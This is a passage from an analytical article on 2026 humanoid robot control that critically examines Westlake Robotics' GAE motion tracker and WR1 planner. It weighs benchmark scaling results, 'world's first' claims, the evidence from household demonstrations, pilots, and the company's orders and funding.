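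The benchmark is not independent, because Galbot researchers led both *HumanTracker* and *Humanoid-GPT*. The company also recorded some of Humanoid-GPT's training data, so the style of the test movements may be more familiar to its own model. Not all the results favor Humanoid-GPT, though. Liu and colleagues asked six doctoral researchers to compare videos of robots, then trained a network to predict their preferences. The network scored the look of SONIC's ground movements slightly higher than Humanoid-GPT's.

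No one has published a score for GAE on this test. Its score on ground movements would be especially informative, because GAE's developers demonstrated crawling and kneeling on real robots, while every tracker in the table failed at least two-thirds of the ground movements.

### What the rise from 76.89 to 92.58 per cent contains

Publicity for Humanoid-GPT focused on a rise in success rate, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in June as going from 76.89 per cent with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler type of network, to 92.58 per cent with Galbot's model. Besides its different architecture, Galbot's final model had 1,000 times as much training data and about 320 times as many parameters. Qi and colleagues report the intermediate results.

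| Network | Training frames | Parameters | Success | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 2 million | 0.25 million | 76.89% | – |
| Small Transformer | 2 million | 5.7 million | 83.26% | Architecture and size |
| Small Transformer | 20 million | 5.7 million | 86.02% | Data |
| Medium Transformer | 200 million | 22.1 million | 88.27% | Data and size |
| Medium Transformer | 2 billion | 22.1 million | 90.43% | Data |
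| Large Transformer | 2 billion | 80.4 million | 92.58% | Size |

Of the 15.7-point total gain, only 6.4 points come from the step that introduces the Transformer, and that step also makes the network 23 times larger. The other 9.3 come from more data and larger Transformers.

Qi and colleagues also report fairer comparisons. With 2 million frames, a larger MLP had a slightly lower success rate than the small one, at 75.25 per cent, so extra size alone probably doesn't explain the Transformer's early lead. With 2 billion frames, a large temporal convolutional network, another older design, reached 89.05 per cent. That is 3.5 points below the large Transformer, a much smaller gap than the publicised 15.7. The Transformer's advantage is clearer in accuracy, as the convolutional network's average error at tracked points on the body was 56.15 millimetres, compared with 43.25 for the small Transformer.

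The closest comparison is between a medium Transformer and an MLP of similar size, both trained on the same 2 billion frames. The Transformer kept improving during training, while the MLP levelled off early. The results are plotted as a curve, so the size of the final gap is hard to read precisely.

Training data can change a model's score substantially even when the architecture stays the same. In *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination*, a SONIC model trained on about 40 hours of motion for 1,100 GPU-hours scored 89.95 per cent, while the released model, trained with far more data and compute, scored 98.41 per cent.

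More data also brings diminishing returns. Increasing the medium Transformer's data tenfold, from 200 million frames to 2 billion, reduced its failure rate from 11.7 to 9.6 per cent. If that pattern continued, halving the failure rate would take roughly 2,500 times as much data. Two points are too few for a firm forecast, but Qi and colleagues note that the gains were shrinking in this range. 机器之心's *超越SONIC！人形机器人“小脑”的GPT时刻来了* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, but it wrongly attributes the rise in the medium model's success rate from 88.27 to 90.43 per cent to an increase from 2 million frames. The lower score came from 200 million frames.

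### Was GAE the first?

The company's best case is that GAE combines several features in a single model. It follows a live operator with the whole body, and engineers can adjust how far ahead it acts without retraining it. At 852 million parameters, it is more than ten times the size of the largest Humanoid-GPT model. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier work rarely made responsiveness an explicit aim of the controller. The iCub teleoperation system from 2021 already acted ahead of its operator, but a general tracker that lets engineers adjust how far ahead it acts may well be new.

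That would support a claim that GAE is the first tracker of this kind, but not that it is the first general motion model. Anticipation was not among the main claims at the launch.

On the public record, the "world's first" claim is wrong, because SONIC already met any ordinary definition of a general motion tracker in November 2025. Its single policy followed thousands of movements it had not trained on, ran on a real humanoid and copied a live operator's whole-body movements. TWIST and GMT appeared even earlier, though they did much worse than SONIC in later tests. The company used the word "upgraded" in its February caption, so it may have had an unpublished version of GAE before SONIC appeared, but no dated public evidence shows what that version could do.

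Galbot makes a similar claim. In June, 机器之心 described its model, AstraBrain-WBC 0.5, as the world's first large foundation model for real-time whole-body control of humanoids. The article also credits Galbot with being the first to demonstrate a scaling law for motion control, meaning that performance improves regularly as data or model size grows. Seven months earlier, Luo and colleagues had reported steady gains from more data, larger models and more computing.

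The article's headline says the model surpasses SONIC, but *Humanoid-GPT* compares it with GMT, TWIST and another tracker, Any2Track. Galbot's researchers didn't publish a direct test against SONIC until August, in *HumanTracker*. Qi and colleagues claim only that, to their knowledge, they are the first to combine a large library of specialists in one GPT-style tracker, train it on 2 billion frames, and study data, model size and diversity together. This narrower claim is more plausible because it specifies what was new.

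### The six-month lead

The company compared itself with foreign teams, so OmniXtreme and Humanoid-GPT, both from China, don't count against this claim. NVIDIA is the most relevant rival. The claim holds only if neither NVIDIA nor any other foreign team could match what GAE did in March before September 2026.

Nobody can check that from the published results. The company released no benchmark scores at the launch, and the scores in the September paper may belong to a later version of GAE. That version completed more difficult movements than SONIC under one rule, but SONIC dates from November 2025, so the comparison doesn't show what foreign teams had achieved by the following summer.

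GAE seems unlikely to have had a broad lead, because SONIC already had live whole-body control and measured results on a real robot before the launch. GAE may have been ahead in something narrower, such as difficult movements or synchronisation with the operator. To show even a narrow lead, the company would have to test its March version against the foreign trackers available by September, on the same movements and with the same delay.

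## From copying a person to working alone

At the March launch, Titan o1 kicked a ball because its operator had judged where the ball was and when to swing.

A robot that works alone has to take over the operator's role. To tidy a room, it must find the toys with its own cameras, decide which to pick up first, and notice if one slips out of its hand. GAE can't do this because it receives no images or instructions. Wang and colleagues plan to add cameras or laser sensors to it, but mainly to help it handle stairs and obstacles. Another model, WR1, decides what the robot should do. Westlake Robotics demonstrated WR1 in October 2026.

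### A planner on top of GAE

Gasgoo's *Henan State-Owned Capital Invests in a Humanoid Robotics Project from Westlake University* (2026) reported in July that the company's "general brain" makes plans, and that GAE executes them and sends data back. In October, 新智元 added that a task-management module organises the instructions, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) and a world model together generate the movements.

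A VLA takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it on robot recordings. The resulting VLA may therefore recognise an air fryer even if none appears in those recordings. A world model predicts how a scene will change, such as how trousers will hang once the robot lifts them by the waist.

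Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, describe layered systems of this kind as two policies. Adapted to GAE, their formula becomes

*z*<sub>*t*</sub> ~ *π*<sub>high</sub>( · | *I*<sub>0:*t*</sub>, *ℓ*)

*a*<sub>*t*</sub> ~ *π*<sub>low</sub>( · | *q*<sub>*t*</sub>, *z*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*I*<sub>0:*t*</sub> stands for the camera images up to time *t*, *ℓ* for the instruction and *q*<sub>*t*</sub> for the readings from the robot's joints and tilt sensors. The upper policy turns the images and instruction into a target movement *z*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the lower policy turns that movement into joint commands *a*<sub>*t*</sub>. In the survey's version, the lower policy also receives images. 新智元 reports that WR1's upper policy also uses the robot's own state.

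GAE works in much the same way as before, except that the target movement now comes from a model, WR1, instead of a person in a suit. The company has not published the format of WR1's output, but to drive GAE unmodified, it would have to contain the same positions, velocities and rotations that the suit supplies.

The main account of the October demonstration, 机器之心's *全球首次！人形机器人用灵巧手自主叠衣，西湖机器人做到了* (2026), calls WR1 "end-to-end". The term usually implies that one training process adjusts everything from camera input to motor output. But the GAE paper describes training without images, and the company's name for the design, "dual pre-training", also suggests two separately trained parts. Kadam and Parsa would call such a system hierarchical.

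A hierarchy lets engineers improve one layer without rebuilding the other. But if WR1 plans a step onto a toy, GAE can react only after the foot has landed on it.

### One sequence for feet, trunk and hands

Many autonomous humanoids, like many teleoperated ones, control the upper and lower body separately. *MotionWAM* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that this keeps the legs from taking part in the task itself, for example by pressing a pedal.

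With separate control, a robot also tends to walk, stop, and only then reach. WR1 instead generates one sequence that covers the body's movement through the room, the trunk's posture and the commands for the hands. The robot can therefore bend its knees, lean its trunk and extend its arm together when it reaches for a toy near the floor.

MotionWAM, which controls a Unitree G1, shows in more detail how this can work. Its model outputs a short code for the whole body, which SONIC converts into joint commands. SONIC doesn't control the hands, so the model sends separate commands to the hands. WR1's hand commands probably bypass GAE in the same way.

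### Memory of recent movement

Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs choose their next action from the current moment alone. Using a longer history takes more computing, and a model trained this way can pick up misleading cues. If the operator always paused before opening the fridge, the model may learn to treat a pause as the signal to open it.

A robot halfway through a turn may get nearly the same picture whether it is speeding up or slowing down, so WR1 keeps what the company calls a long- and short-term record of its motion. This helps it identify the current phase of a movement.

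Besides remembering movements, the robot has to keep track of which steps of a task it has finished, so that it doesn't go back to the fridge for more corn. The task-management module may do this, but the company hasn't explained how.

### Planning while moving

Large models are slow for controlling a walking robot. MotionWAM produces about 4.9 plans a second on a data-centre graphics processor, or one every 0.2 seconds. A controller running at GAE's rate issues ten commands in that time. If the robot stopped to wait for each plan, it would move in jerks.

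The standard remedy is to output a "chunk", a list of future actions, and to calculate the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Suppose each chunk covers one second and takes 0.2 seconds to calculate:

1. At 0.6 seconds, the model takes a new picture and starts on the next chunk. The robot keeps following the old one.
2. The new chunk is ready at 0.8 seconds. Its first ten commands cover the time that has just passed, so the robot skips them.
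3. The robot switches to the new chunk at its eleventh command.

If the two plans disagree, the robot can lurch when it switches between them. For example, the old chunk might take it round the left of a chair and the new one round the right. WR1 reduces this risk by taking the robot's current trajectory into account when it generates the next one.

The robot still acts on old pictures. In this example, if the model takes a picture every 0.6 seconds, each picture is 0.8 seconds old when the robot stops using it. A swinging clothes rack can move a long way in that time. The company hasn't published how long WR1's chunks are or how long they take to calculate, which would indicate how quickly the robot can respond to a change.

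GAE has less to predict when movements are planned than when the robot copies a live operator. The next movements are already in a buffer, so software can send each one slightly early.

### Teleoperation as a way to record examples

The suit is still useful if the goal is a robot that works without an operator. When a person makes the robot put corn in an air fryer, the system can record the camera images, the robot's joint readings and the stream of target movements. A VLA can learn from this recording once it is paired with an instruction. Training adjusts the model until its output, given the same images and instruction, resembles what the operator did.

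新智元 reports that GAE runs the robot both while people record demonstrations and while WR1 works alone. Using one controller for both is an advantage because an operator's commands include corrections for that controller's systematic errors.

Suppose the robot's hand sags 3 centimetres when it holds a full basket. The operator raises their own hand until the basket is at the right height, so the recorded target is 3 centimetres too high. If WR1 learns that target and GAE carries it out, the hand sags by the same amount and the basket ends up at the right height. A stiffer controller that let the hand sag only 1 centimetre would leave the basket 2 centimetres too high.

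By the same reasoning, the company's older recordings probably fit a little less well whenever it changes GAE enough to alter how the robot moves.

Errors can also build up over time, even with a shared controller. If WR1 leaves the hand slightly off course, the next picture differs slightly from anything in the recordings, and the next action may be worse. Operators can help by recording recoveries as well as clean attempts, for instance by dropping a toy and picking it up again.

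For Zheng and colleagues' method, an operator with a VR headset, two hand controllers and two ankle trackers recorded 200 demonstrations of each of nine tasks. The method used SONIC both for recording and for autonomous work. Assuming each demonstration took one minute, including time to reset the objects, the recording took about 30 hours. Westlake Robotics hasn't said how many recordings it used for the October demonstration.

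### Does the data have to come from a humanoid?

Wang Donglin argues that a humanoid model needs recordings of a humanoid's whole body, and he rejects cheaper substitutes. The company says these recordings are scarce. They are also expensive, because each hour of recording requires a robot, an operator and a place to work.

Each of the cheaper sources of data has a limitation. Video from a camera worn on the head of a person cooking shows the task but contains no robot commands. Recordings from a pair of robot arms on a workbench contain commands but do not cover walking or balance. A simulator can provide commands and cover walking and balance, but cloth and friction are hard to simulate accurately.

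Westlake Robotics trains GAE on easily obtained data, including videos and animations. This works because GAE only has to learn how bodies move. WR1 also has to learn which movement suits which scene, so it needs images and actions recorded together.

The field has been moving towards training on human video. Kadam and Parsa note that *π*<sub>0</sub>, an influential VLA, was trained on roughly 10,000 hours of robot recordings, while NVIDIA's more recent GR00T N1.7 used 20,000 hours of first-person human video. *HuGe* (2026) applies the idea to whole-body humanoid control. Its model learns mainly from first-person human demonstrations, with robot data added to adapt it to the robot's body and teach it particular tasks.

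MotionWAM directly tests how much each kind of data contributes. The model trains in three stages, first on about 2,136 hours of first-person video, which is mostly useful for predicting what happens next in a scene, then on varied recordings of G1 robots, and finally on the 200 demonstrations per task. Zheng and colleagues removed the first or second stage and repeated five tasks on the real robot, with 20 attempts at each.

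| Training | Lift basket | Retrieve item | Load cart | Toss garbage | Kick ball | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 80% | 90% | 75% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Without first-person video | 70% | 75% | 60% | 35% | 55% | 59% |
| Without the varied G1 recordings | 65% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 42% |

Leaving out the robot recordings lowered the success rate by 28 percentage points, far more than chance would explain with 100 attempts per version. Leaving out the video lowered it by 11 points, which could be partly chance, although the rate fell on all five tasks. Wang is therefore right that humanoid recordings matter a great deal, but video probably helped too, and the test gives no reason to reject it. The comparison is imperfect because the video stage included footage from humanoid robots as well as people.

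The variety of training data may matter as much as the quantity. Kadam and Parsa describe experiments with *π*<sub>0.5</sub>, a successor to *π*<sub>0</sub>, in which data from other robots and other places was important for success in unfamiliar homes. Web data had no statistically significant effect on overall success. These results suggest that Westlake Robotics would benefit more from recording in many real buildings than from making more recordings in one laboratory.

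### The October household demonstration

The company published two demonstrations on 9 October. In the first, a humanoid took trousers from a clothes rack while the rack swayed and two T-shirts on it swung. It draped the trousers over its arm, threw a T-shirt to a pair of robot arms that folded it, then turned and spread the trousers on a table. A second humanoid helped to fold them. Each robot tracked the other's movements and the changing shape of the cloth.

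In the second, a humanoid opened a fridge, took out corn, turned around quickly to an air fryer, pulled out the basket and put the corn in. It then squatted, grabbed a storage basket and gathered up soft toys, and finally went to the bed and straightened the quilt. 新智元 says the robot did all this in one run, without anyone resetting it or giving it a new instruction for each part.

机器之心 describes the toys as scattered all over the floor, whereas 新智元 says the robot swept them off a sofa and a coffee table. The difference matters a little because sweeping toys off a table into a basket is easier than picking them up from the ground.

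The two accounts also aren't independent. 机器之心 labels its article as a release, and the two share much of their wording. Neither account identifies the humanoid as Titan o1.

This is still a large advance since March. The robot moved between three areas, changed height several times and handled cloth, a door, food and a basket, all apparently without an operator. Cloth is especially hard to handle because it changes shape whenever the robot touches it, so a fixed plan for gripping it won't work reliably.

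The company calls the trouser folding the world's first public demonstration of a humanoid folding a garment by itself with multi-fingered hands. Each part of that description narrows the claim. In September 钟 reported that a Westlake Robotics machine with grippers had folded a sweater, and that a humanoid with multi-fingered hands had folded a towel. 新智元 acknowledges that Figure, an American humanoid maker, had already shown simple fabric handling. It argues that WR1 surpasses Figure's Helix model because of the swaying rack and the cooperation between robots, but it is comparing the two companies' videos, with no common test.

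### What one good run can hide

The company doesn't give a success rate or the number of attempts for either humanoid demonstration. It also doesn't say whether WR1 had trained in the same rooms with the same objects. No outside group has reported testing WR1.

These omissions matter more in a long chain of tasks. The kitchen-to-bedroom sequence has at least eight steps: opening the fridge, taking the corn, reaching the fryer, pulling out its basket, inserting the corn, gripping the storage basket, gathering the toys and straightening the quilt. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all eight succeed with probability *p*<sup>8</sup>.

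| Success at each step | Success of the whole chain | Average attempts for one clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 11% | 9 |
| 90% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 98.7% | 90% | 1.1 |

A single unbroken video is consistent with every row of the table. A robot that can retry a failed step would do better than the table suggests, but a household would need performance close to the last row, and the video can't show whether WR1 has reached that level.

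机器之心 reports a 100 per cent success rate and a fastest time of 36 seconds for robot arms running WR1, which folded clothes at earlier exhibitions, but it doesn't give the number of attempts. Ten successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true rate as low as 74 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and a hundred in a hundred with a rate as low as 97 per cent. The arms are also fixed to a base and don't have to keep their balance, so their success rate is weak evidence of how reliable the humanoid is.

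VLAs also commonly struggle in new surroundings. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to a scene. Moving the air fryer to a different counter, or replacing the trousers with a pair the robot hasn't handled, would be a more informative test than repeating the original sequence.

### Rivals with published trials

Zheng and colleagues ran MotionWAM on a G1 with a gripper on each arm and one camera on its head. The nine tasks included wiping a whiteboard, loading clothes into a washing machine, pushing a cart, sorting drinks and vegetables onto shelves, and kicking a ball into a goal. MotionWAM attempted each task 20 times and succeeded in 137 of the 180 attempts, or 76.1 per cent. GR00T N1.7, the best of the other models they tested, succeeded in 43.9 per cent after training on the same demonstrations.

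MotionWAM starts from a world model trained to predict video. To test whether this model was responsible for the improvement, the team also built a version that started from a model of similar size trained on still images and text. That version almost always failed the tasks that involved a lot of walking. This supports the company's decision to include a world model in WR1, though WR1 may use its world model differently.

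MotionWAM stalls when an object leaves the camera's view, and the team did not test it on objects very different from those in training. It threw garbage into a bin in only 9 of 20 attempts, but the other figures are more credible because the team published that result.

Other teams have reported comparable trials. *Language-Forcing* (2026) describes a way to train a robot model to connect its predictions with language. The method raised the average success rate from 53.33 to 71.33 per cent across five tasks, including moving a clothes rack, opening a door and preparing food, with 30 attempts per task. *HAF* (2026) reports an average score of 70.5 per cent on seven long tasks, such as loading laundry, against 53.3 for the best existing model. *Z-sight* (2026) describes trials of six everyday tasks on a G1, with 10 attempts at each.

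*ω-0* (2026) is perhaps the closest to WR1's demonstration. Its 11 real household tasks include cleaning and handling laundry, and like MotionWAM, it sends its plans to SONIC. Several teams, not only Westlake Robotics, therefore use one model for planning and a general tracker for balance.

As with the motion trackers, scores from different teams' tests can't be ranked against one another. But they suggest that good humanoid systems in 2026 completed roughly three-quarters of the fairly short tasks they were specifically trained for. WR1's demonstration was longer than most of these tasks, and folding trousers may well be harder than any of them, but the published material doesn't show whether WR1 would succeed more often.

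郑 reports that Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, has proposed a much stricter standard. Wang says a humanoid will have its "ChatGPT moment" when it can complete about 80 per cent of the tasks people give it, by voice or text, in about 80 per cent of unfamiliar settings. MotionWAM comes close to the first 80 per cent, but only on tasks it has practised. Wang expects humanoids to meet the full standard in two to ten years.

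### Pilots and the training site in Longyou

Customers have so far used Westlake Robotics' machines mostly in places where an operator can stay involved or an occasional failure does little harm. In July, Gasgoo listed their uses as logistics patrols, data collection and performances for tourists. By September, 钟 reported "large-scale" pilots in research and education, entertainment, power inspection, emergency rescue, and the textile and footwear industries, and included a picture of Titan o1 in a supermarket.

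The reports don't give the number of robots, their daily working hours or how often a person has to step in. They also don't distinguish robots running WR1 from robots that copy an operator. A performance for tourists needs no autonomy, and a power company could inspect a site with a teleoperated robot.

The company also counts on these pilots for training data. 郑 says more deployments should bring more data and a better model, which could then handle more settings, but that it isn't yet clear whether this cycle will work. It may be slow to start, because customers have little reason to take on robots that can't yet do the job.

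An agreement with the government of Longyou, a county in Zhejiang province, could help with this. According to 智东西, the company and the county will build a training site that covers the whole county. Gasgoo reports that Titan o1 robots will collect whole-body movement data in real workplaces and homes there. These would provide the variety that a laboratory lacks. In August the site was still a plan, and the reports gave no opening date or number of robots.

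A Hangzhou regulation that took effect in May 2026 has also made such trials easier. It encourages public institutions to open their premises to robots and supports the sharing of public data.

### Orders and funding

Most reports put the company's orders at nearly 100 million yuan, including those from 智东西 and Gasgoo in August and 钟 in September. But the interview with Wang that 网易 published in August puts them at hundreds of millions of yuan. The larger figure might include preliminary agreements that the smaller one leaves out, but no report explains the difference.

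Even the lower figure, about 14.5 million US dollars, is substantial for a company that began operating in December 2023. If all of it is for robots, it would buy roughly 240 at the unverified price of 60,000 dollars each. The orders cover research and teaching, data collection, and power inspection. Universities and data collectors buy robots to develop them further, so their orders are weak evidence that the robots can already replace human work.

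The company also names Alibaba, Intel, JD.com and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology as partners. Gasgoo says the partnerships help build the company's collection of movement data, but doesn't say whether any partner has bought a robot.

Such uncertainty is common in the industry. Lucia (2026) reports in *China's Humanoid Robot Boom, Part III* that Chinese humanoid deployments range from purchases to preorders and pilots, and that large repeat orders remain limited. Jiang Han, a researcher Lucia interviewed, considers repeat orders and how long customers take to recover the cost the best signs that a robot solves a real problem. Westlake Robotics has not published data on either.

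Investors have been less cautious. In June the company received more than 100 million yuan from a fund of the state-owned Henan Investment Group. In August it announced nearly 100 million more in a round led by Haiyuan Capital, bringing its total to 500 million yuan from four rounds in six months. Larger rivals still raise far more. Galbot, which developed Humanoid-GPT, raised 2.5 billion yuan in a single round in March.

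On 11 September the company announced a further round of "several hundred million" yuan and listed WR1 first among the uses for the money. Added to the earlier 500 million, that should bring the total to at least 700 million. Five days later, however, 郑 put the total for all five rounds at "over 500 million". The September amount may include the money announced in August, since the company treats both as parts of one Series A, but it has not published a breakdown.
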